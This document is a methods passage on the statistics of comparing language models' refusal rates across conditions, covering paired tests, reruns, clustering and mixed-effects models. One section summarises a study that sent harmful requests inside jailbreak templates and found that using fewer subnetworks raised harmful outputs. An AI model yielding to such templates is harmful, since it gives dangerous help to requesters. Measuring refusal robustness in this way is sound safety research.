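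One study tested versions of Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. A version that stored intermediate results at lower precision got 1,241 questions wrong that the original got right, and 1,042 right that the original got wrong. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.00002. Another compressed version lost 1,095 questions and gained 1,106, and showed no sign of being worse. The share of questions that flipped was almost the same for both versions, at 9.0% and 8.7%. An earlier proposal treated a flip rate of 5% or more as a warning sign, which would have flagged both. The flip rate measures how much a model's behavior changed, while McNemar's test checks whether the changes were mostly in one direction.

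Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which tests only for deterioration and halves the p-value when the observed change is in that direction. This suits a company that wants to know whether compression did harm. A profile can raise or lower refusals, so a refusal study should normally use a two-sided test, unless the researchers committed to a direction before they saw the data.

They also combine results from several benchmarks in three ways, which could equally serve for categories of requests such as medicines and weapons:

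- The pooled test adds up b and c over all categories and runs one McNemar test. In simulations it had the most power when all categories got worse to the same degree.
- The "max drop" test takes the category with the largest standardized drop and compares it with the largest drop in simulated coin tosses. It worked best when only one category got worse.
- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the categories' p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. Its power was between the other two.

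Flagging a model when any of the three is significant at 5% could raise the false positive rate to as much as 15%.

Another recommendation is to remove questions whose answers are unlikely to flip, since they cost money and add nothing to the test. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed more than 40% of the questions but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by the lower-precision version. Refusal researchers can do the same with requests that a model always answers or always refuses. The result then describes only borderline requests, and the difference in refusal rates is larger because the same net number of flips is divided by fewer requests.

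### More than one sample per request

Pooling repeated samples distorts McNemar's test just as it distorts the standard error of a single rate. If the model gives each of the 800 requests the same response ten times in each condition, and the researchers count every repetition as a new pair, they get 480 flips in one direction and 240 in the other, and a chi-square of 80 instead of 8. Kübler and colleagues point out that counting repetitions this way can make the p-value arbitrarily small.

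The remedy is again to keep one number per request, here the share of refusals with the profile minus the share in the anonymous condition. The standard error of the average difference is √(s²/R), where s² is now the variance of these R differences. With one sample per condition, the differences are the earlier scores of +1, −1 and 0, so this is the same method extended to repeated samples.

In the small table with four requests and three samples, the differences between Profile 1 and the anonymous condition are 0, 1/3, 0 and 1/3. Their average is 17 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.6 points. The ratio of the average to its standard error is 1.7, but this means little because the normal approximation can't be trusted with four requests.

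A permutation test avoids the approximation. If the profile makes no difference, the two condition labels are interchangeable for each request, and swapping them only changes the sign of that request's difference. The test randomly flips or keeps the sign of each difference, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. If k of m random averages are at least as far from zero as the observed one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). Adding 1 to both counts keeps the p-value above zero.

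With four requests, we can list every combination of signs. Only two of the differences are nonzero, so there are four combinations. Two of them give an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/4 = 0.5. The normal approximation would have given 0.08, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The computer has to swap all K samples of a request together. Shuffling the 2K responses individually tests a narrower hypothesis, that the profile doesn't change any request's refusal propensity. A profile that raises refusals for some requests and lowers them equally for others violates this hypothesis even though the average difference is zero. In the example with ten identical repetitions, shuffling individual responses would put the 3-point difference about 12 standard errors from zero, while swapping whole requests gives the correct 2.8.

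Researchers sometimes reduce the K samples to a majority vote so that they can still use McNemar's test. This discards information, because a request that goes from one refusal in ten to four in ten counts as unchanged. Kübler and colleagues measured a similar loss with answers scored on a continuous scale. For one compressed model, the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001 on the original scores and 0.042 after they rounded each score to 0 or 1.

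### Rerunning an unchanged model

Researchers can see how many flips arise without any treatment by running the same condition twice and analyzing the two runs as if they were different conditions.

Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) ran a large paired comparison in *SafeStart*. They studied models that pass each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks, and tested whether using even fewer to save time weakens refusal. They sent each model 472 harmful requests, both plainly and inside two jailbreak templates, texts designed to discourage refusal. Another model labeled each response safe or harmful. For Qwen1.5-MoE under one template, using fewer subnetworks changed 101 responses from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe, a net increase in harmful responses of 18.4 percentage points.

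To judge such changes, they reran seven unmodified models four times with the requests in a different order. The models always chose the most probable next word, but the order affects which requests a model processes together in a batch, and the resulting numerical differences can change a response. Across the resulting 84 comparisons, up to 12.5% of the labels changed, but the net change was never more than 2.75 points. Four of the 84 McNemar tests had a p-value below 0.05, close to the 4.2 expected by chance, so the test's false-positive rate was about right. A change of 18.4 points is far larger than any the reruns produced.

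Potraghloo and colleagues found an exception in an eighth model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, for which one rerun differed from the first run by 3.6 points (p = 0.0005). All four reruns had fewer harmful responses than the first run, which suggests that the first run was unusually high. Using fewer subnetworks raised harmful responses by 1.2 points relative to the average of all five runs, but would have appeared to lower them by 0.6 points relative to the first run alone. When a study compares many conditions with one anonymous run, an unusually high or low anonymous run distorts all the comparisons in the same direction.

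Reruns can also reveal an effect that McNemar's test misses. On plain requests, using fewer subnetworks turned 14 of Qwen1.5-MoE's responses harmful and 14 safe, so the net change was zero. But those 28 changed labels were significantly more than the 9 that changed in a rerun. A profile could likewise leave the refusal rate unchanged while altering which requests the model refuses.

Flips can come from labeling errors as well as from changes in the responses. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching alone changes refusals. A closer check of 63 apparent flips found that the model's behavior had changed in only 17. In a separate test of 55 flips, 22 recurred with the standard software and none with a version designed to make results independent of the batch. The discordant pairs are the responses most worth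 checking by hand, because there are few of them and the test result depends only on them.

In the running example, reruns would provide the repeated samples needed to separate the sampling variance from the request variance. If a request has propensity p, two runs of the same condition disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Tango derives the equivalent result for two identical medical treatments, and warns that many discordant pairs do not by themselves show that two treatments differ. For two different conditions with propensities p and q, the probability of a flip is

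p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms are the sampling variance, and the last is the squared true difference. Suppose rerunning the anonymous condition flips 5% of the requests and rerunning the profile condition flips 6%. The sampling variance is half of each rate added together, 2.5% + 3% = 5.5%. The flip rate between the conditions is 9%, which leaves 3.5% for the average squared difference. Its square root is 19 points, so the profile would be changing the propensities of individual requests by far more than the 3-point average difference, some upward and some downward.

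For a claim about these 800 requests only, the standard error would then be √(0.055/800), or 0.83 points instead of 1.06. McNemar's test is somewhat too conservative for such a claim because it also accounts for the variation from sampling the requests.

### Where the test breaks down

McNemar's test depends on the number of flips, so a study with many requests can still have too few. If all flips go in the same direction, the chi-square version needs at least four for a p-value below 0.05, the mid-p version five and the exact version six. A model that refuses almost none of 800 harmless requests may produce fewer flips than that. The result is then non-significant whatever effect the profile has, and Tango's interval shows which differences remain possible. The expected number of flips also determines how many requests a study needs.

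Dependence between requests is a more serious problem, because the fair-coin argument assumes that the flips are independent. Suppose the 72 flips in the running example come from 12 questions, each in six wordings, and all wordings of a question flip together. There are then only 12 independent flips, 8 in one direction and 4 in the other. The chi-square falls from 8.0 to 1.3, and the p-value rises from 0.005 to 0.25. The mid-p and exact versions don't help, since they also assume independent flips. Potraghloo and colleagues guarded against this in a later test set of 889 requests by leaving out near-duplicates. This removes similarly worded requests, but two differently worded questions about the same drug can still flip together.

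## Errors shared within requests and within profiles

Researchers often produce the 800 requests in a refusal study by writing a few dozen templates and having a language model reword each one, or by putting different drugs into the same sentence. The tested model tends to treat all variants of a template alike, as it does repeated samples of one request.

Responses also share profiles, since all 800 responses in a profile condition come after the same text. If a biography mentions a chemistry set, the model may become more cautious on many requests at once, whatever identity the biography was meant to represent. Profiles can also resemble one another, for example when a model writes five biographies in one message and gives them all the same tone.

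Statisticians call any such group a cluster. How much clusters distort a test depends on their size and how similar their members are.

### The design effect

Take m responses from one cluster, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. This ρ is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is also the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs. Counting each pair in both orders, there are m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ², so the sum of the m responses has variance

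mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent responses would have given mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Clustering multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect, and the standard error by its square root. The design effect rises from 1 when the ICC is 0 to m, the number of observations per cluster, when the ICC is 1. At an ICC of 1, a whole cluster provides only as much information as one observation.

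Economists call the same quantity the Moulton factor. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) stress in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the second term grows with cluster size, so even a tiny correlation can matter. An ICC of 0.01 gives a design effect of 1.07 in clusters of 8, but 9 in clusters of 800, which triples the standard error.

Suppose the 800 requests of the running example are 100 templates in eight variants each, and the differences between conditions have an ICC of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the paired standard error rises from 1.06 to 1.63 points. The 3-point difference is then 1.8 standard errors from zero instead of 2.8. The p-value rises from 0.005 to about 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 6.2 points. The study is about as precise as one with 333 unrelated requests.

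Correlations of this size occur. Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the ICC that each ratio implies if all clusters are the same size.

| Benchmark | What the questions in a cluster share | Questions per cluster | Clustered error divided by naive error | Implied ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A text passage | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
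| MGSM | A math problem, translated into ten languages | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | A text passage | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The translations in MGSM are the closest match to reworded requests. However, all three ratios are for a single score, and the ratio for a difference between conditions can be quite different.

### The clustered standard error of a difference

In practice nobody needs to know the ICC in advance, because the data show how strongly the clusters vary. Let dᵢ be the difference for request i (+1, −1 or 0 with one sample per condition), d̄ the average difference and n the number of requests. Miller gives a formula that amounts to

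SE = √( sum over clusters of [ sum within the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄) ]² ) / n

The inner sum adds the deviations in one cluster. If the profile affects all variants of a template in the same direction, the deviations accumulate and the squared sum is large, but if the deviations are unrelated, they partly cancel. When every request is its own cluster, the formula reduces to the ordinary paired standard error.

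With clusters of equal size, the calculation is almost the same as averaging the differences within each template and treating the 100 averages as the data. In the running example, these averages would have a standard deviation of 16.3 points, which again gives a standard error of 16.3/√100 = 1.63 points. In the earlier case, where 72 flips came from 12 questions in six wordings each, the formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The difference is 1.2 standard errors from zero, in line with the chi-square of 1.3.

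The relevant ICC is that of the differences, which can be much lower than that of the refusals. Suppose the model refuses nearly all variants of the doctor's-note template and answers nearly all variants of the cleaning-products template. The refusals in each condition might have an ICC of 0.6. But pairing removes each template's general tendency to be refused, leaving only variation in the profile's effect. If the profile added the same 3 percentage points to every request's probability of refusal, the differences would have an ICC of zero, however similar the variants were.

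Applying the ICC of 0.6 to the paired difference would give a standard error of 2.4 points and a p-value of 0.21, which is too pessimistic. Even an ICC of 0.2 for the differences means that the profile's effect varies a lot. The variance of a single difference is 0.089, and a fifth of that is 0.018, so the profile's effect on a template would have a standard deviation of about 13 points.

Repeated samples need no extra step, because all samples of a request belong to the same template. The researcher averages them as before and then clusters by template.

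Weidener and colleagues compared refusals by successive versions of Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts, with five samples clustered within each prompt. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, 112 samples changed from answer to refusal and one changed the other way, which gives a McNemar chi-square of 107 with the continuity correction. After a majority vote over the five samples, 23 prompts changed to refusal and none changed the other way, which gives a chi-square of 23 without the correction. The conclusion is the same, but the evidence comes from 23 prompts rather than 113 independent changes.

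### When clustering is the right choice

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to cluster depends on the study's design and can't be settled by the data alone. They recommend clustering if researchers sampled whole clusters from a larger population of clusters, or assigned the treatment to whole clusters. If researchers did neither, they should not adjust the standard errors, even if doing so would change them. The paper therefore rejects clustering whenever responses look alike, and by the largest groups available, as a safe default.

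Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half. They drew a random 1% of all units and assigned the treatment to units at random. The ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered standard error was 0.100. Over 10,000 repetitions, intervals based on the ordinary error were accurate, while those based on the clustered error were far too wide, because the sample included every cluster and there were no unseen ones that could have changed the average.

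In this simulation the ICC of the regression's residuals was only 0.001, which would have led a researcher to expect clustering to make no difference. But the clustered standard error was 25 times as large as the unclustered one, because the treatment effect varied so much between clusters. For the same reason, the ICC of refusals is a poor guide to whether clustering matters.

In the running example, every request appears in both conditions, so the treatment is not assigned by template. Whether to cluster by template therefore depends on whether the 100 templates represent a larger set of possible templates. If they do, the clustered standard error is 1.63 points. If a company wants to know only about its own 100 templates, and the variants are a random sample of possible phrasings, variation between templates no longer adds to the standard error, which falls to 0.94 points. The same responses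 give a p-value of 0.07 for the claim about templates in general and 0.001 for the claim about the company's own templates.

Profiles usually meet the second condition of the rule. When a study compares women with men, the researcher assigns an identity to each biography, and all responses to that biography share that identity. The biography is therefore the cluster, even if the model answers thousands of requests about it.

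### False positives from shared wording

Ignoring this kind of cluster can invalidate a test. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied market research with simulated customers. They used ten language models to simulate shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes, and asked whether each shopper would buy a product that a customer had mentioned. The same statistical problem arises when comparing refusal rates.

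To count false positives, the researchers wrote 50 rewordings of one message about buying sneakers, split them into two halves and compared the halves as if they were two different messages. Both halves described the same product, so a test at the 5% level should have been significant about 5% of the time. In some settings, standard paired tests across shoppers were significant in more than 80% of comparisons. With 50 shoppers, the sign test, which like McNemar's test counts changes in each direction, was significant in 31% to 72% of comparisons. These figures exclude one small model that always answered yes.

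The false positives occurred because a wording that made one shopper more willing to buy often had the same effect on the others. The test treated the 50 shoppers as independent, although they were all reacting to the same few phrases. Adding shoppers made the false positives more frequent. When Helm and Priebe instead averaged over the shoppers for each wording and randomly flipped the sign of each wording's average difference, the false positive rate with 50 shoppers was between 2% and 8%.

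The result depends on the two halves having different wordings. As written, the paper's formal model gives a wording the same shift in both messages, and that shift would cancel in a paired difference. When a refusal study sends identical requests in both conditions, the effects of shared request wording cancel to the extent that they are the same in both.

Pairing by request does not protect against errors from the wording of the profile. Suppose that biographies of the same identity differ in their true refusal rates with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If a researcher picks two of them at random and compares them on 800 requests, with a paired standard error of 1.06 points, McNemar's test will be significant about 49% of the time, although the identity is the same. With 8,000 requests, it will be significant about 82% of the time. The test correctly detects that the two texts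 have different effects, but this is not evidence of an effect of identity.

The model that labels the responses can also introduce a shared error. Messing had three judge models rate the safety of 141 responses under several prompt wordings. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance of the average rating, and disagreements between judges about particular responses for another 17%. In this application and one on political ideology, naive standard errors, which ignore such shared choices, were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included them. If one judge labels both conditions, its general strictness largely cancels from the difference, but a tendency to judge responses more strictly when they mention the user's illness would not.

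### One odds ratio with two intervals

Weidener and colleagues show how much the choice of cluster can matter in a refusal study. They tested whether Anthropic's models refuse biology prompts more often than other models do, using 12,684 responses from 18 models, four of them Anthropic's, to 141 prompts. A logistic regression that adjusted for task type and risk level gave an odds ratio of 21.03. This means the odds of refusal (the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of an answer) were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others.

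| Clustered by | 95% interval for the odds ratio | Standard error of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 14.58 to 30.34 | 0.19 |
| Model | 5.70 to 77.55 | 0.67 |

The estimate is the same in both rows, but its standard error on the log scale is 3.6 times as large when clustering by model. Clustering by prompt is appropriate for a claim about these 18 models on new prompts. A claim about Anthropic's models in general rests on only four models, because all of a model's roughly 700 responses share the same maker. Weidener and colleagues accept this and call the wider interval "the honest answer to the unit-of-analysis question".

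The paper also reports an ICC of 0.022 for the prompts and takes this as support for clustered standard errors without a model that includes random effects. This ICC is hard to reconcile with another number in the same paragraph, the variance between prompts of 0.405 on the log-odds scale. In a logistic model, the variance of a single response on that scale is π²/3, or 3.29. The usual formula then gives

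ICC = 0.405 / (0.405 + 3.29) = 0.11

This is five times the reported figure. The paper describes the 0.022 as a share of "total outcome variance", so it may refer to the raw zeros and ones, where ICCs tend to be lower. Readers need to know which scale an ICC is on before they can interpret it or use it in another study.

Even an ICC of 0.022 gives a design effect of 3.0 for the overall refusal rate, because each prompt received about 90 responses (18 models, five samples each). An ICC of 0.11 gives 10.8. Both ICCs matter less for the comparison between Anthropic and the rest, because every model received the same prompts and much of the prompt effect cancels. The similarity of responses from the same model matters more. Weidener and colleagues estimated both variances together and found 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts.

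### Clustering in two directions

A claim about new requests and new profiles has to allow for both kinds of clustering at once. The two groupings cross, since every request goes to every profile, so neither can absorb the other. Two-way clustering calculates the variance of the difference three times with the clustered formula and combines the results:

variance = variance clustered by template + variance clustered by profile − variance clustered by cell

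A cell contains the responses to one template with one profile. The clustered formula sums the products of deviations over all pairs of responses in the same cluster. Pairs that share a template enter the first term, and pairs that share a profile enter the second. Pairs in the same cell share both, so they enter both terms, and subtracting the last term removes the duplicate.

An invented study sends the 800 requests with ten profiles, five of which mention an illness. The standard error of the difference is 0.9 points when clustered by template, 1.6 when clustered by profile and 0.6 when clustered by cell. The two-way standard error is √(0.81 + 2.56 − 0.36), or 1.7 points. The larger one-way error often dominates the two-way error, and in this study the larger one is the error clustered by profile.

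Clustering by template also accounts for the overlap that arises when researchers compare many profiles with a single anonymous condition. If ten profiles share one anonymous response to a request, that response enters ten differences, all of which belong to the same template.

For the odds ratio of 21, adding the two variances on the log scale gives an interval of roughly 5.4 to 82, only a little wider than the interval clustered by model. This leaves out the subtraction, which would narrow the interval slightly.

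With few clusters, the subtraction can produce a variance estimate that is too small or even negative. A common fallback is to use the larger of the two one-way variances. One alternative is to resample profiles and requests together, as Helm and Priebe did with personas and wordings for their standard errors. Another is to fit a multilevel model with crossed random effects.

### Too few clusters

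Clustered standard errors rely on an approximation that improves with the number of clusters, not the number of responses. It works well with 100 templates if each has a similar number of responses, but it can fail badly with five profiles. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests may then reject a true null hypothesis far more often than they should or, less commonly, far less often.

Suppose five biographies of the same identity raise the refusal rate by 1, 2, 3, 3 and 6 points compared with the anonymous condition, an average of 3. For simplicity, we ignore the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

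| Method | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered formula, normal distribution | 0.75 points | 1.5 to 4.5 points | 0.00006 |
| Corrected variance, t distribution | 0.84 points | 0.7 to 5.3 points | 0.02 |
| Sign flips by biography | none | none | 0.06 |

The second row includes two corrections. The first multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, because deviations from an estimated average are slightly too small. With five clusters, this raises the variance by a quarter. The second replaces the normal distribution with a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails because the standard error is itself uncertain. A 95% interval then extends 2.78 standard errors on either side with five clusters, 2.26 with ten, and 1.98 with 100, instead of 1.96. Under two-way clustering, the degrees of freedom should be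 based on the smaller of the two cluster counts.

If clusters differ in size, the method of estimating the variance also matters. The most widely used method applies a correction like the one above. Another, the jackknife, leaves out each cluster in turn and measures how much the estimate changes. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, simulations going back to 2002 suggest that the jackknife usually gives the most reliable tests, though they are sometimes slightly conservative. For a simple average over clusters of equal size, the two methods give the same variance estimate.

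The t distribution still assumes that the biographies' effects are roughly normal, and five biographies are too few to check this. The sign-flip test in the last row does not need this assumption. It is the permutation test for paired requests, applied to whole biographies instead of requests. Only two of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs give an average as far from zero as 3 points, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. This is the smallest p-value the test can produce with five clusters, and getting below 0.05 requires at least six.

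Two bootstrap methods are also available. The pairs cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters with replacement and recalculates the estimate each time. It works with almost any model, but for a simple average it reproduces the uncorrected standard error, here 0.75 points, so it does not solve the problem of having only five clusters.

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in the data and changes the signs of its residuals:

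1. Fit the regression with the effect of interest set to zero, and save the residuals.
2. For each cluster, draw +1 or −1 at random and multiply all its residuals by that number.
3. Add the new residuals to the fitted values, run the full regression and record the ratio of the effect to its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of ratios at least as far from zero as the original one.

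MacKinnon and colleagues recommend this version as one of the methods to use in most cases. It is particularly useful when the regression includes other variables, such as the type of request. For the plain average of five equal clusters, it gives the same p-value as the sign-flip test because it also has only 32 sign patterns.

Reshuffling is also possible when each cluster falls entirely under one condition. There are 3,060 ways to choose four of the 18 models in RefusalBench. Only eight of these sets have an average refusal rate at least as high as that of the four Anthropic models, so the p-value is 0.003. The published p-values are 5 × 10⁻⁶ with clustering by model and about 10⁻⁵⁹ with clustering by prompt. The effect still looks real, but the evidence is much weaker than the smallest p-value suggests. Even 0.003 may be too low, because three of the Anthropic models have overall refusal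 rates between 74.6% and 75.0% and may be near-duplicates for this purpose.

### What five biographies can show

The same questions apply to Li and colleagues' study of biographies and refusals. It tested only GPT-3.5, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues have since covered many more models, so its refusal rates are now mostly of historical interest. But its tables are detailed enough to check what its significance tests measure.

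GPT-3.5 wrote five biographies for each identity in a single message. The researchers put each biography before 45 requests for censored information, 30 left-leaning political requests, and 30 right-leaning ones. Refusal counts for each request are out of 50 per identity, or ten samples per biography. The researchers then used a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) to test whether refusals depended on the identity, the request, and their combination.

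An ANOVA computes F, the variation between groups divided by an error term that measures the variation within them. A large F gives a small p-value. For gender and censored information, F was 5.5 and the p-value was 0.02. The published table has no row for the error term, but dividing the variation attributed to gender, 12.8, by F gives an error term of 2.3. Single responses coded as 0 or 1 could not vary that much. An error term of 2.3 is consistent with counts of refusals out of ten, with one count for each biography and request. If the table was computed from such counts, it also implies a gap of 32 percentage points between liberal and conservative biographies on right-leaning requests, which matches the difference between the published rates of 76% and 44%.

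The error term is therefore the variation among the five biographies' counts for the same request. The ANOVA treats the 45 counts of one biography as 45 independent observations, so it can't distinguish a biography that raises refusals across all requests from many small, unrelated deviations. Its p-value applies only to these particular biographies and can't be generalized to new ones.

The female biographies drew about 3.4 points more refusals than the male ones, with a standard error of 1.4 points. A rough test of whether the difference extends to new biographies treats each biography as one unit, which means comparing five with five and using a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom. Even if all biographies of the same gender have the same true refusal rate, the p-value is just under 0.05. If the true rates within each gender have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error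 rises to 1.9 points and the p-value to about 0.12.

The political result is much more robust to differences between biographies. Even if the true refusal rates of biographies with the same politics had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 32-point gap would have a standard error of 6.5 points and a p-value of about 0.001.

Generalizing to new requests requires another change of error term, because an identity's effect may differ from request to request. The ANOVA measures this variation as the interaction between identity and request. Dividing by the interaction instead of the error term reduces F for race and censored information from 32 to 15. That is still far larger than chance would explain, so the choice of requests is not the main weakness of this result.

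A greater weakness is that each identity's five biographies came from one message. Li and colleagues recognize that biographies written together are not independent. Each identity has only one cluster at the message level, and no correction can estimate from one observation how much messages vary. The only direct evidence comes from comparing two Black sets and two White sets. The message affected the results for censored information but had no detectable effect for political requests, though two pairs are weak evidence that there is none.

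Li and colleagues accordingly limit their claims to "a particular set of personas and whether they differ from each other", which the ANOVA can support. A claim about women or Asian-Americans as users would need several independently written sets for each identity, with the set as the unit of analysis.

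## Multilevel models with requests and profiles as random effects

A multilevel model, also called a mixed-effects model, has a separate term for each source of variation and jointly estimates their sizes, whereas a clustered standard error allows for shared variation without identifying its sources. The model can show, for example, whether a profile raises the refusal propensity of every request a little or of a few requests a lot, and how much refusal varies between biographies of the same identity.

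### The model term by term

The model predicts log-odds instead of probabilities. At a refusal propensity of 20%, the odds of refusal are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 0.25, or −1.39. A propensity of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 2% has log-odds of −3.89. Log-odds can take any value, so adding effects together never produces a propensity below 0% or above 100%.

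For one request sent with one profile, the model is

log-odds of refusal = baseline + condition effect + request intercept + request-specific condition effect + profile effect + profile-by-request effect

The table gives invented values for the pickpocket question sent with Profile 1.

| Term | What it captures | Value | Present when anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Log-odds for a typical anonymous request | −2.0 | Yes |
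| Condition effect | Average effect of adding a profile | +0.2 | No |
| Request intercept | How much more often the language model refuses this request than a typical one | +1.5 | Yes |
| Request-specific condition effect | How much more than average profiles in general affect this request | +0.4 | No |
| Profile effect | How much more than average this profile raises refusals | +0.3 | No |
| Profile-by-request effect | Anything peculiar to this profile with this request | −0.1 | No |

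In the anonymous condition, the log-odds are −2.0 + 1.5 = −0.5, a propensity of 38%. With the profile, the six terms add up to log-odds of 0.3, a propensity of 57%. Each sample is a refusal with that probability, so the model needs no separate term for sampling noise.

The baseline and the condition effect are fixed effects, meaning each is a single number to estimate. The other four terms are random effects. The model treats the request intercepts, for instance, as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates that distribution's standard deviation. Statisticians call the request-specific condition effect a random slope.

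Request and profile effects are crossed because every request is paired with every profile. Rewordings are nested within templates because each rewording belongs to only one template, and biographies are nested within identities because each biography describes only one identity.

The random effects a study can estimate depend on which observations it repeats. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, give a rule for psychology experiments that also applies to requests and profiles. Requests need a random intercept if each has more than one response, and a random slope for condition if each has more than one response per condition. Biographies need no random slope for identity, since each appears under only one identity. To separate the profile-by-request effect from sampling noise, researchers need several responses to the same request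 with the same profile.

The running example has one profile and one sample per condition, so a model fitted to it can estimate only the baseline, the condition effect and the request intercept. With one profile per condition, the profile effect cannot be separated from the condition effect.

In the R package lme4, the full model is

`refused ~ profiled + (1 + profiled | request) + (0 + profiled | profile) + (0 + profiled | profile:request)`

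Here `profiled` is 0 for anonymous responses and 1 for all others.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

The case for treating test materials as random goes back to the psychologist Herbert Clark, who in 1973 criticized researchers who had many people respond to a small set of words, averaged each person's responses over the words, and tested the difference against the variation between people. That test supports a claim about new people reading the same words, but the researchers were making claims about language in general. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, Chang and Lane (2016) restate a consequence of the fallacy: if the analysis ignores variation between the words, the probability of a false positive approaches 100% as the number of people grows. In a refusal study, this probability also approaches 100% as the number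 of requests grows if the analysis ignores variation between profiles.

Clark proposed combining two tests. F₁ compares the effect with its variation across people, and F₂ compares it with its variation across words. The combined statistic is

min-F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

With two conditions, each F is the squared difference divided by a squared standard error, so using min-F′ amounts to adding the two squared standard errors. For the earlier invented study of ten profiles, this gives a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 1.7 from two-way clustering.

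One reply to Clark was that min-F′ is too cautious. Journals adopted a weaker convention, accepting a result if F₁ and F₂ were each significant. Barr and colleagues explain that this can fail because variation between words can make F₁ significant and variation between people can make F₂ significant, even if the true effect is zero.

Another reply was that designs that use the same materials in every condition, as most refusal studies do, need no test across materials. Many psychologists drew this conclusion from a 1999 article by Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues, but Raaijmakers rejected that reading in 2003. In a passage that Chang and Lane quote, he wrote that using the same materials solves the problem of badly matched conditions but "does not eliminate the issue of generality".

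Chang and Lane illustrate the point with two invented data sets in which people rate ice cream and cake in the same three flavors. Each person's average ratings are the same in both data sets, so a test across people gives p = 0.001 for both. In one data set, ice cream scores higher in all three flavors, and a mixed-effects model gives p = 0.019. In the other, ice cream scores 3.0 and 6.3 points higher in two flavors but 1.3 points lower in the third, and the model gives p = 0.18. A profile that raises refusals sharply for some requests and lowers them for others creates the same uncertainty about its effect on new requests.

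In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) extended the argument to experiments in which people respond to photographs or descriptions of members of a social group. They replaced Clark's approximation with a mixed-effects model with crossed random effects for participants and stimuli, and showed that ignoring either source of variation causes substantial bias. In a refusal study, a biography used to represent women is a stimulus of this kind.

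Researchers have been slow to adopt this advice. In two 2015 issues of a leading psychology journal, Chang and Lane found 34 articles that aimed to generalize to both new people and new stimuli, but only 12 used a suitable mixed-effects model.

Modeling requests as random effects supports only limited generalization in refusal research, because nobody draws requests at random from a list of all borderline requests. The population is effectively the set of requests that the same researchers could have written by the same method. Random effects account for the uncertainty from having only some of those requests, but not for the bias from a method that produces unusual ones.

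### Why random slopes matter

Many analyses include random intercepts for requests and profiles but no random slopes. These models account for some requests being refused more often than others, but assume that a profile shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for every request.

Pairing largely cancels a request's intercept but not its slope. If slopes vary across requests, a model without random slopes treats repeated responses to the same request as independent evidence about the average effect.

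Barr and colleagues measured false positive rates in simulated experiments where the true average effect was zero but individual effects varied. Each item appeared in both conditions, as requests do in a paired refusal study.

| Analysis | False positives with 12 items | False positives with 24 items |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-effects model with intercepts and slopes | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Mixed-effects model with intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% |
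| F₁ alone, ignoring variation between items | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| F₁ and F₂ both significant | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| min-F′ | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The intercepts-only model did worse than ignoring the items altogether.

In the earlier rerun example, sampling variance was 5.5% and the true differences between conditions had a standard deviation of about 18 points across requests. With ten samples per request and condition, the standard error for new requests would be 0.7 points, but an intercepts-only analysis would give roughly 0.3. With one sample per request and condition, the two standard errors nearly agree, because the noise then includes the variation between slopes.

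Barr and colleagues recommend the "maximal" model, which includes every random effect that the design can support. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) object that this unnecessarily reduces power when slopes vary little. They simulated response times for 50 people and 20 items with an average effect of 25 milliseconds. When the true slopes did not vary at all, the maximal model had 36% power, compared with 46% for the intercepts-only model. The maximal model's false positive rate was 3.0%, which is stricter than necessary.

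They instead propose starting with the maximal model and removing random effects as long as the fit does not get significantly worse, using a lenient cut-off of 0.2. In their simulations, this recovered much of the lost power when slopes varied little, and the false positive rate was not much above the maximal model's highest rate. Barr and colleagues had already tested similar procedures and found only small gains in power. They also found extra false positives when the slopes varied slightly, because such variation is often undetectable in small data sets.

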